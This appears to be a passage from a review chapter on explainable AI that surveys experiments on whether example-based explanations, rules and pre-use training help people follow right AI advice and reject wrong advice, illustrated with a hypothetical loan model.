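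The first study, Warren and colleagues' experiment, is the most relevant to teaching. The language models had probably seen the formula for blood alcohol in training, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it with an invented rule and unnamed features. Eight of the 14 models exactly reproduced the human order of the three conditions (counterfactual, causal and control). Three conditions can be ordered in six ways, so random guessing would produce about two exact matches. One older open model, Gemma 3 27B, had a negative correlation.

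Agreement on the direction of the ranking was weakest in the study in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model's training data. People did best with information about both the data and the model. The rankings from Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet correlated negatively with the human ranking there, although both models had matched the human order exactly on the blood alcohol task. Kenny and colleagues found that the language models had trouble interpreting the information and using feedback from earlier attempts. The differences between the human groups were also small. In a text version of the study on AI advice, the models did so well without advice that explanations could improve their results only slightly.

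A language model's results may match people's well even if it does not learn as they do. Kenny and colleagues put the training examples in the prompt, so the models had access to them during the test, while Warren and colleagues' participants had to rely on memory. Larger samples would not remove this difference. With 100 responses, the models reproduced on average 93% of their full-data comparisons, but this measures agreement with the models' own ranking, not people's.

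The human ranking is also less certain than the comparison assumes. Warren and colleagues established only that counterfactuals beat the control. A model that swaps causal explanations with the condition ranked just above or below them gets a correlation of 0.5 instead of 1, but still agrees with that result. Of the 14 models, 13 ranked counterfactuals above the control, which random guessing would do half the time.

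## Do people follow right advice and reject wrong advice more often?

A loan officer who uses the model at work can already see its advice, so the officer doesn't have to predict it, only decide whether to follow it. Success now means making the right decision, whether or not it matches the model's advice.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that the two can come apart, since people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust. Neither measure shows whether people rely on the system at the right times. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice:

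| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose the loan model is right about 80 of 100 applications, and three officers use its advice in different ways.

| Officer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | All advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
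| Follows everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Judges each application | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 | 84 |
| Follows four in five at random | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 68 |

The officer who judges each application and the one who picks at random follow the advice equally often, but their results are 16 decisions apart. The officer who follows everything does fairly well without judging anything. When only two decisions are possible,

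right decisions = right advice + wrong advice rejected − right advice rejected

so an officer improves on the model only by rejecting more wrong advice than right advice. This is hard to do with an accurate model. If the model were right about 98 applications, an officer who caught both errors but also rejected three pieces of right advice would do worse than the model alone.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. In 20 of them, people gave their own answer, saw the advice and could then change their mind. This allows two more precise measures:

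relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement does not show whether the advice had any influence. Researchers have not settled on one set of measures, and "over-reliance" has more than one meaning. In the review's main text, it means accepting any wrong advice, but the formula in the appendix counts only cases where people changed a right first answer to a wrong one.

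Asking people for a first answer may also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the advice. People who see the advice immediately, as many do at work, may be less careful.

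Raees and Papangelis list three studies of explanations that use examples and report "no effect" on appropriate reliance. They did not combine the effect sizes, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used people without relevant expertise and seven only simulated an AI. Individual experiments show more clearly when examples help and when they do harm.

### Rules and paired cases for insulin advice

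Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) directly compared rules and examples in *Evaluating XAI*. They asked healthy people to imagine having type 1 diabetes and using a system that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. The system was fictitious, and the researchers wrote its explanations.

In their illustration, the temperature is 8 degrees and the system advises a lower dose. With a rule, the patient reads that the system would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. With examples, the patient reads about two past days, one at 7 degrees when a lower dose proved correct and one at 31 degrees when a normal dose proved correct. The examples give less information about the boundary between the two doses, which could lie anywhere between 7 and 31 degrees.

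The first experiment tested understanding. Three groups of 15 people received rules, examples or no explanation. They studied 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted its advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. Six factors, including alcohol, exercise and sleep, could affect the dose, and three others had no influence.

People who had seen rules were better at naming the decisive factor than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). Examples made no significant difference (p = 0.796). The benefit of rules on this measure was large, with the type of explanation accounting for about 41% of the variation, although the abstract describes the benefit of rules for understanding as small. The groups did not differ significantly in prediction (p = 0.264).

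This combination is possible because each factor moved the dose in only one direction, so someone could correctly predict a lower dose but give exercise as the reason when it was alcohol. The task was also partly common sense, since people without explanations named the right factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Rules also made people rate their understanding higher, but these ratings did not correlate with how well they predicted the advice (r = −0.007).

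The second experiment, with 45 different people, tested decisions. Some of the system's thresholds were now wrong. For example, the correct rule was to take more insulin above 26 degrees, but the system took heat into account only above 31. People first practised on 18 situations and learned after each decision whether it had been right. The system's advice was wrong in six of these situations. They then made 30 decisions while seeing the advice and explanations.

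Rules and examples both made people follow the advice more often than no explanation did (p = 0.049 for rules and p < 0.001 for examples). The result for rules is fragile because it excludes one person who followed only a third of the advice, and including that person changed the analysis. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved decisions (p = 0.192). In Röber and colleagues' trial with house prices, ranges of counterfactuals also increased reliance without improving prediction.

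Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. Their measure counts all the advice that people followed, right or wrong, so this is an inference. With two possible doses and advice that is right two thirds of the time, the size of the effect on wrong advice depends on what happened to accuracy:

change in wrong advice rejected = 1.5 × (change in accuracy − change in advice followed)

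If people followed advice 10 percentage points more often and their accuracy stayed the same, they would reject wrong advice 15 points less often. If their accuracy also rose by 10 points, all the extra advice they followed would have been right. Accuracy was highest with examples, but the study was too small to rule out chance. An experiment would need roughly 120 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of the explanations on accuracy as large as the one observed.

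The examples were also designed to persuade. Each pair showed one case where the given advice had proved correct and one where different advice had proved correct. Patients saw only successes, so they had no reason to doubt the system, although it was wrong a third of the time.

Van der Waa and colleagues say the main reason for the lack of improvement is that both styles explain single decisions and leave out the rationale behind the system's behaviour. Some participants said afterwards that they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. However, the experiments did not test this reason, because no group received an explanation of the whole system. The rules were also more general than this reason implies. Each one gave a threshold that applied to other situations, so someone who remembered the rules could have pieced together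 much of how the system worked.

The reason fits the second experiment less well. A person who knew every threshold in the system would still not know which ones were wrong. To reject the system's advice on a 28-degree day, the person must also know that 28 degrees requires more insulin. That knowledge has to come from the person's expertise, from feedback or from training before use.

### Similar meals and lists of ingredients

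Buçinca and colleagues measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. People looked at photographs of 24 meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave answers that were right for 75% of the meals. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals with a statement that they were above or below the limit, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Of the 102 people analysed, 65 saw both kinds of explanation, 19 saw the advice alone and 18 had no AI.

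| Explanation | Right decisions when the advice was right | Right decisions when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meals | 78% | 63% |
| List of ingredients | 81% | 48% |

The 15-point difference for wrong advice is significant (p = 0.01), but the 3-point difference for right advice is not. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results. The photographs could help people spot the AI's mistakes. In one case, the AI confused churros and chocolate sauce with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the churros with the photographs of similar meals could see that they were different foods.

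Overall accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. The explanations helped, but people would have scored 75% by always following the AI. With similar meals, people rejected about 16 pieces of wrong advice and 17 pieces of right advice per 100 meals, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The published results do not split the 68% by whether the advice was right, so it is unclear whether the photographs made people better at spotting errors than advice alone did, or only better than the lists did.

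Of the people who saw both kinds of explanation, 65% put more trust in the AI that gave ingredient lists and 63% preferred it, although they caught fewer of its errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also gave 183 people a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for real use. They saw the same meals, with the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. This time, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. The proxy task therefore did not reveal the difference in how well people caught errors, and it produced the opposite preference.

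Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to people avoiding mental effort when they can. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge a meal by skipping it and accepting the advice. People in the proxy task found ingredient lists more demanding than photographs, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making real decisions therefore skipped the lists and accepted the advice. In a small follow-up study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay attention to the explanations.

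This is a fair warning about simulation tests, which are also proxy tasks. But fidelity may still be useful, because this proxy task used the same cases for explanation and prediction. A person who has learned where a model makes mistakes may still use that knowledge at work, but a separate test is needed to find out whether they do.

### Nearest neighbours against heat maps

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) ran the largest experiment whose results favour examples, reported in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*. They showed 320 people photographs with an image classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. Half the participants saw photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the other half saw only dogs, of 120 breeds.

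Each person worked with one display, and some saw only the confidence score. Others also saw a heat map or the three training images whose embeddings in the network's last convolutional layer were closest to the photograph's. One of the heat maps marked the most noticeable object in the photograph without using the classifier. Everyone also saw a short definition of the label and three random training images from that category, so even people without an explanation had some examples.

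A third of the photographs had correct labels. The classifier had mislabelled another third, and the rest were adversarial images, altered to fool it. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

| Display | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (Grad-CAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
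| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the heat map that ignores the classifier. People did about equally well with either heat map, which suggests that they learned little about the classifier from Grad-CAM. On dogs, people shown nearest neighbours did significantly worse than people shown no explanation. All the results for dogs are poor, given that someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

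This is largely because the system took neighbours only from the category that the classifier had predicted. When the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, all three neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, which was evidence against the label. The neighbours could also confirm a correct label, for instance when a photograph of half-hidden African hunting dogs appeared beside clear pictures of them. But if the classifier confuses two similar breeds, the nearest images of the wrong breed look right to anyone who does not know dogs.

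How well explanations work on dogs also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the results for unaltered photographs in the proportions found in the original data, where most labels are correct. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts any label above a fixed confidence score. The rule was right 81.1% of the time on dogs. People with confidence scores or heat maps did worse, and people with nearest neighbours did slightly better, at 82.9%. In general, people with explanations were more willing to accept the classifier's labels, which greatly reduces their accuracy when two thirds of the labels are wrong but improves it when most are right.

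In a smaller test with machine learning researchers, six who used nearest neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time. This agrees with the main result on ImageNet, but 11 people are too few to add much evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked three standard scores that measure how well a heat map picks out the object in an image. Their correlation with people's accuracy was never above 0.22. So these scores, like people's preferences in the experiment with meals, were a poor guide to appropriate reliance.

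### Mistakes that look more reasonable

A twin system can explain why a network misread a 6 by showing 0s that look like 6s. This makes the error easier to understand, but perhaps also easier to accept. *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) tested this with handwritten digits in two experiments with 349 people in total. People rated how correct each of the network's answers was, from 1 to 5. Some saw the three nearest training images with their labels, and others saw three unrelated digits.

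| | Wrong answers, similar cases | Wrong answers, unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (165 people) | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Second experiment (184 people) | 1.40 | 1.24 |

Both differences are significant but small, and similar cases had no clear effect on the ratings of right answers. People still firmly judged the wrong answers to be wrong. They did not have to accept or reject any answers, so the result is not evidence of over-reliance. A slightly higher rating may only mean that people found the error more excusable after seeing some 0s that looked like 6s.

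Ford and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers, from 3% to 60% in the first experiment and from 4% to 28% in the second. Trust depended on this share, not on the explanations. They conclude that people trust the network less once errors rise above about 4%, but the next level they tested was 12%, so the drop could begin anywhere between the two. The second experiment used only 25 images, so 4% was one mistake and 12% was three. Adults are experts at reading digits, so they may forgive a machine less for misreading a 6 than for misjudging a loan.

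Trust fell as the error rate rose, which is good news. Similar cases made individual mistakes look a little better but did not make people trust a network that was often wrong. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, also found that explanations affected only how people saw errors. Their three studies cover the same range of error rates and probably include the two experiments above, so they are not independent confirmation.

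People may have avoided being misled only because they could read the digits. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 English speakers familiar Arabic numerals and numerals from Kannada, an Indian language with its own script. Each of the AI system's answers came with three similar training images, and 43% of the answers were wrong. Participants also had a printed guide to the symbols.

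| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers recognised as right | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of wrong answers (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |

People missed the Kannada errors because they did not know how much a handwritten symbol can vary before it becomes a different one. They were not rushing, since they spent about 15 seconds on each wrong answer in both scripts. People cannot learn this limit from three similar-looking neighbours unless they also see similar-looking symbols from other classes.

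Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people find errors in Kannada, the unfamiliar script. But the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped, did harm or made no difference, because everyone received them. It does show that similar cases are not enough to protect people who lack expertise. These people still rated the explanations of Kannada errors 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness on average.

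### What people like

People tend to like cases as explanations, even for bad advice. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson showed 89 people predictions about whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The system based each prediction on the most similar past case and showed that case as the explanation, either alone, with a table or text comparing it with the new case, or with the nearest case that had the opposite result. People rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation was good and convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

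Participants gave all four displays favourable ratings on average, although about half the predictions were wrong and nobody had told them so. Wrong predictions affected the ratings, but Gates and colleagues could not establish whether they raised or lowered them. Describing the similarities did not significantly improve on showing the case alone. It also did not matter whether people had watched the system narrow down its search by asking them questions.

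People rated the display with the opposite case lowest. On whether the explanation was good, it averaged about 0.4 points less than the display with the table. These low ratings are a problem for teaching, where a pair of cases on either side of the boundary is more useful than a single case. The opposite case may have lowered the ratings because it gave people a reason to doubt the prediction, which is useful when half the predictions are wrong. Gates and colleagues measured only ratings, so they could not tell whether the opposite case helped people recognise bad predictions.

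An older study, summarised by Gates and colleagues, had similar results. It used past cases to explain advice on whether to admit patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, to hospital. Adding the nearest case with the opposite outcome had little effect overall, but people found it useful when they thought the advice was wrong. Gates and colleagues also describe a breast cancer study in which 11 people responded very positively to similar cases. Neither study shows that doctors make better decisions with similar cases.

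### What people know and what the display includes

Most of these results fit the idea that similar cases help people who can see for themselves when a case does not match. People can compare churros with sweet potato fries, but most cannot compare two breeds of dog or two Kannada numerals. A 2020 experiment described by Ford and colleagues fits less neatly. In it, 33 people who were not botanists judged a leaf classifier that was right 71% of the time, and some ways of displaying examples improved their appropriate trust. Differences between leaves may be easier for a beginner to see than differences between breeds, so the visibility of the differences may matter more than the person's expertise.

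When people cannot judge how well a case matches, they depend on the information shown with it. Nguyen and colleagues took all the neighbours from the predicted category, so the neighbours' labels always agreed with the classifier. The insulin study showed past days with their outcomes, but only successful ones. Neither display could include a similar case that the system got wrong, which would be the most useful warning.

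In the earlier example, the loan model wrongly refuses retirees with large savings. The lender's file might have three earlier loans to such people. If the screen shows only the model's output for each, the officer sees three more refusals and has good reason to follow the advice. If it also shows that all three borrowers repaid, the officer has good reason to reject the advice, even without knowing anything about retirement or savings. None of these experiments tested the same set of similar cases both with and without their true outcomes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

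The lender would also run out of such cases. The three loans are on file because someone approved them before the model was in use. Once officers follow the model's refusals, the lender no longer learns which refused applicants would have repaid, so new files will show the model's decisions on similar applicants but not whether those decisions were right.

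## Can people be taught in advance where a system fails?

All of those explanations appeared beside the case a person had to decide. A lender could instead teach its officers, before they use the loan model, which kinds of applicant the model judges well and which it judges badly. Such a lesson covers regions, meaning groups of similar cases, and officers have to recognise for themselves which region a new applicant belongs to.

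### A learner who remembers examples

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) developed a way to choose examples for this training. Like other forms of machine teaching, it needs a model of the learner. They assume that people first decide whether to let the AI answer, and otherwise answer alone. They also assume that before the training, people decide by habit, for instance by letting the AI answer whenever they feel unsure.

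Each teaching example adds a memory with an action attached, either "rely on the AI" or "don't", and a radius within which the lesson applies. If a new case falls within the radius of several remembered examples, the closer ones count for more. The person relies on the AI if

Σ K(new case, "rely" examples) > Σ K(new case, "don't rely" examples)

where K is similarity and the sums include only examples whose radius reaches the new case. If there are none, the old habit applies. An ordinary nearest-neighbour rule would instead apply the closest lesson however remote the case was.

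Suppose the lender runs the loan model on ten old loans, and similarity depends only on the applicants' savings, in thousands. The model is right about the seven applicants with savings of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and wrong about the three with savings of 80, 90 and 100. An officer working alone would be right about three in four applicants in either group, but by habit follows the model every time.

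| Lesson | Applicants the officer now judges alone | Average mistakes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 |
| "Don't rely" at 90, radius 5 | 90 | 2.25 |
| "Don't rely" at 90, radius 10 | 80, 90, 100 | 0.75 |
| "Don't rely" at 90, radius 65 | 25, 30, 80, 90, 100 | 1.25 |

The algorithm works out the right action for each labelled case by comparing the AI's error with the person's expected error. It then tries each example with each possible radius, keeps the pair that most reduces the simulated learner's mistakes, and repeats. In this case, no single lesson reduces mistakes more than the one in the third row. A second example from the reliable region would add nothing, because the officer already follows the model there. An officer who always judged alone would need the opposite lesson, which is to rely on the model when savings are no more than 15 away from 15.

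The designers can also require every case within a radius to have the same right action, which would exclude the last row. Under this condition, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag prove that the algorithm achieves at least 63% of the reduction in errors that the best set of the same size could. The proof assumes that people learn exactly the intended radius.

Teaching helped simulated learners who met the assumptions. Four examples raised their accuracy on a picture-sorting task from 91.0% to 96.3%. In another simulation, the learner was still 6.4 percentage points short of ideal choices after 30 examples, compared with 16.7 points without teaching. The shortfall grew to 13.5 points when the algorithm did not know where the learner tended to make mistakes, so the algorithm needs fairly good information about the person.

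### What people do with each example

A human learner goes through four steps with each example. The learner decides on the case, then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and the recommended action. The learner then sees two contrasting cases, one just inside the region and one just outside, along with a list of words typical of the region. Finally, the learner writes down a rule.

The loan officer would decide on the applicant with savings of 90, find out that the model was wrong, and compare the files at 80 and 30. The officer might then write "don't follow the model for people with large savings". This rule leaves it unclear whether to follow the model for an applicant with savings of 55.

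To test the method, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of three groups. Participants answered questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, or pressed a button to let a simulated AI answer. There were 11 topics, and the AI was always right on some and always wrong on the others. One group studied nine examples with the new method. Another studied 18 examples chosen with LIME, without the contrasting cases or typical words. The third had no training but, unlike the other two, could see the AI's answers during the test.

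The test had 15 questions, of which the AI would get seven right and eight wrong. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much the words in each answer overlapped with those in the correct answer.

| Group | Overall | Questions left to the AI | Questions answered alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, all 50 people | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| New method, 25 with accurate lessons | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
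| New method, 25 with other lessons | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |
| LIME | 52.9 | 48.1 | 56.9 |
| No training | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

Training with the new method barely changed the overall score, although the untrained group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. Trained people did better on the questions they answered themselves and worse on those they left to the AI.

The researchers read the written lessons without knowing the test scores, and judged that 25 of the 50 people had correctly identified where the AI was strong and weak, compared with 14 of 50 with LIME (p = 0.02). The 25 with accurate lessons scored 9 points higher than the other 25 (p = 0.01). Part of that gap might have existed even without the training, because careful readers probably write better lessons and also answer more questions correctly.

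Even the people with accurate lessons used them poorly. They left about eight of the 15 questions to the AI, which was right on 53% of those. On these averages, they relied on it for roughly 61% of the questions it would get right and 47% of those it would get wrong, although their own rules were on the screen. Letting the AI answer also saved them from reading the passage, which may have tempted them.

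### Why the other half missed the lesson

Of the 25 people without accurate lessons, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong property. One example was a question about which of two plants is native to more continents, and the intended lesson was that the AI is bad at questions about plants. One person wrote that the AI was bad at "multi-faceted questions about continental species". Another thought it did better when a question repeated phrases from the passage. The other 11 people wrote irrelevant lessons, such as "AI focus on the institution", which may reflect a lack of effort more than a flaw in the teaching.

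The mistaken rules were often sensible guesses, because a question's topic, form or type of answer could each explain a failure. This AI's failures depended on topic only because the researchers had built it that way. They had first examined a real question-answering model and found no topic on which it did significantly worse, but it did do worse on "why" questions and on a group of questions that asked what two things had "in common". People who thought the wording caused the failures were therefore considering something that did explain some of a real model's weaknesses.

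### Describing the regions in words

One remedy is to tell people what the cases in a region have in common. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this with a program called IntegrAI. It uses records of how well people do alone and when they rely on the AI to search an embedding space for regions where people's usual choice is wrong.

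A language model drafts a description of each region from 15 cases inside it and five outside. The program then finds the outside case that fits the draft best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to account for both. In one example, the first draft described highways at night but left out that the roads were empty. After the program found a busy city street that resembled the draft, the language model changed the description to uncongested highways.

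During the training, called onboarding, people decide on a case from each region and get feedback. They then read a description of the region, the recommended action, and how accurate people and the AI are there, and can browse more cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues tested the training on two tasks. In the first, about 50 people per condition tried to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The second used multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI released in 2022.

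| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, recommendations during use only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Training significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights (p = 0.042), even though the untrained group had also read a summary of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group saw no descriptions but practised with feedback on examples from regions found by an older method, and scored 80.4%. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues note that this was not significantly better than no training, and conclude that the gain came from more than familiarity with the task. But the two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about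 1.9, so practice could explain much of the gain.

On the exam questions, training had no effect. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues suggest that people needed it less because GPT-3.5's explanations often admitted uncertainty.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons. They use two measures to decide whether a group of questions is worth a lesson:

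coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

The minimum error ratio was 0.5, meaning that the model gets at least one question in three wrong. On a test of school mathematics, five skills met this condition for GPT-3.5 and together covered 38% of its errors. The exam questions also contained such groups, so a lack of patterns does not explain the earlier result.

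Automatic methods were less successful at finding the patterns. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), IntegrAI's descriptions averaged at most 3.25 when compared with the known patterns. A language model that was simply given all the errors and asked what they had in common scored above 4 on one set of questions but close to 3 on several others.

Stringham and colleagues also argue that accuracy is the wrong measure, because someone may correctly expect the AI to fail on a question without knowing the answer. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the descriptions from the 2023 study, and asked again. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures (p = 0.0009). They had no control group, and people saw the same questions both times, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about them twice. Knowing when the AI will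 fail is most useful when there is an alternative, such as a colleague who can review the application.

The lessons made people worse at anticipating failures in some subjects. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 12% for questions on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% for global facts. People seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that did not clearly fit them. So even when a region is described in words, people still have to judge which cases it includes.

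### Tutorials on what a model has learned

A tutorial can instead teach people the patterns a model uses, so that they can apply them to their own decisions. Lai, Liu and Tan tried this with hotel reviews in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020). Half of the reviews were genuine, and half were written by people who had only imagined a stay. A simple linear model identified the invented reviews with 86% accuracy, partly from patterns people might not expect. For example, the word "Chicago" suggested that a review was invented, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

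In the first experiment, 480 people judged 20 reviews each without help from the model. Five groups of 80 had a tutorial first and a sixth did not. The tutorials were written guidelines, ten reviews with the model's most important words coloured, or both. People who had a tutorial were right about 60% of the time, and 74% of them called it useful. Only the guidelines and the ten randomly chosen reviews were significantly better than no tutorial. Reviews chosen by an algorithm were no better than random ones.

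Interviews with 16 students suggest why the gains were small. Those who had only the guidelines said there were too many to remember, and all 12 who studied examples were confused about why particular words pointed to one answer or the other. In a second experiment, everyone had a tutorial, and adding coloured words during the task raised accuracy above 70%. In a third, tutorials still helped people who saw coloured words during the task, so training and live assistance can complement each other.

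These tutorials could not teach people where the model fails, because the model had classified all ten example reviews correctly.

### Data and descriptions

Finding weak regions requires cases with known answers that were not in the AI's training data, and a record of how people perform. For the traffic lights, the record came from only 25 people. Known answers can be harder to get, as with the lender's refused applicants, and people can't be taught about a failure that doesn't appear in the cases with known answers.

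Some regions may also have no useful description. When Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag grouped questions by the real model's embeddings, one group had unusually many errors but no apparent theme. IntegrAI had trouble recovering regions that its designers had planted in simulated data. It scored 0.02 for road photographs and 0.17 for exam questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues propose searching for regions and descriptions together, so that the program returns only regions that people can understand. This would make the lessons clearer, but people would not learn about failures outside those regions.

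A program that can locate the weak regions could also send those cases to a person, which would make training unnecessary. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag reply that the law or accountability rules may require a human to make every decision, and that people sometimes have information the AI lacks. As a compromise, the program could show a recommendation whenever a case falls in a known region. But in the 2023 experiments, recommendations without training did not significantly improve accuracy on traffic lights, and they may have reduced it on exam questions (p = 0.10).

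### Forgetting and model updates

All of these experiments tested people soon after training. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) included a delayed test. The study used the taxi and skateboard tasks from Lee and colleagues' work, and had people correct mistaken demonstrations or explain their reasoning. Narayan suggests that these exercises improve retention, but the results were only trends and did not support the study's hypotheses about retention. The lessons also covered how a robot behaves, not where it fails.

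A lesson can go out of date even if people remember it perfectly. Suppose the lender updates the loan model to consider savings, and it becomes right about all ten old applicants. An untrained officer who follows the model now makes no mistakes. The trained officer still relies on their own judgment for the three applicants with large savings and makes 0.75 mistakes on average, so the old lesson is now worse than no lesson.

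Stringham and colleagues' results suggest that lessons about where a model fails could often go out of date when people switch models. Five mathematical skills met the study's threshold for GPT-3.5, but only one did for the later GPT-4o, so at least four of the five lessons would no longer have applied for someone who switched.

When the model is updated, the lender can reuse much of the work. It can run the new model on the same labelled cases, compare the results with existing records of how people perform without a model, and teach only the regions where the right action has changed. Officers would still have to be told about the update and replace a habit that used to work.

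None of these training experiments changed the AI after the lesson. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It reanalysed a chess study in which the quality of the AI's advice suddenly dropped. People's performance fell sharply, then partly recovered over the next ten trials. They had learned what to expect by using the AI, not from a lesson. An officer whose model improves rather than worsens may adapt more slowly, because someone who no longer consults the model on certain cases has little chance to notice that it now gets them right.

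## Can examples show what a model will do on unfamiliar data?

The lender's old files are all about salaried employees, and its new branch serves farmers. Sheh and Monteath's claim that teaching explanations build trust in how a model generalises matters most in a case like this one. The hope behind the claim rests on three premises:

1. The examples reflect the rule that the model follows.
2. The person works out that rule from the examples.
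3. The rule still describes the model on new data.

If all three are true, an officer who has studied salaried applicants can predict the model's decisions about farmers. Whether they are true depends partly on the purpose of the examples. Yang and colleagues point out that an explanation may be meant to convey the boundary near one case or the behaviour of the whole model. Examples chosen to show the boundary near one case can do so well without teaching an officer anything about how the model treats farmers.

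### Two rules that fit every example

The loan model computes 2 × income − 3 × debt and approves applicants who score 60 or more. Suppose no past borrower had a debt above 25. Imagine a second model that uses the same formula and cut-off but counts any debt above 25 as 25.

| Applicant | Loan model | Capped model |
|---|---|---|
| Income 45, debt 15 | 45, refuse | 45, refuse |
| Income 53, debt 15 | 61, approve | 61, approve |
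| Income 70, debt 25 | 65, approve | 65, approve |
| Farmer with income 80, debt 40 | 40, refuse | 85, approve |

An officer who has seen only salaried applicants cannot tell which of these models the lender uses. The evidence fits more than one rule, a problem called underdetermination. Better explanations of the same cases would not help, because both models give every applicant on file the same score, and both would require an income of 52.5 from the refused applicant with a debt of 15. Seeing a thousand more salaried applicants might correct an officer who had the slope of the boundary wrong, but it would not show which of the two models is in use.

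The capped model is quite realistic. A decision tree normally sets its thresholds between values in its training data, so a tree trained on this file could not distinguish a debt of 26 from a debt of 40.

One example from the new range would distinguish the two models. The lender can enter an income of 80 and a debt of 40 and show the officer the result. But a refusal would not rule out a cap at 60, so the lender would need more examples at higher debts.

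Knowing the form of the model helps much more. If the officer knows that the boundary is a straight line, they can rule out every capped rule. They can then use pairs of cases at debts of 0 and 30, half a thousand either side of the boundary, to locate the boundary at a debt of 60 to within 1.5 thousand. The lender can state the form of the loan model in a sentence, but usually nobody can do this for a neural network.

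### Examples that suggest a false meaning

To learn what part of a network does, researchers often look at the inputs that activate it most strongly. These examples are a kind of teaching explanation because they suggest what the part will respond to in future. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that such examples can be consistent but misleading.

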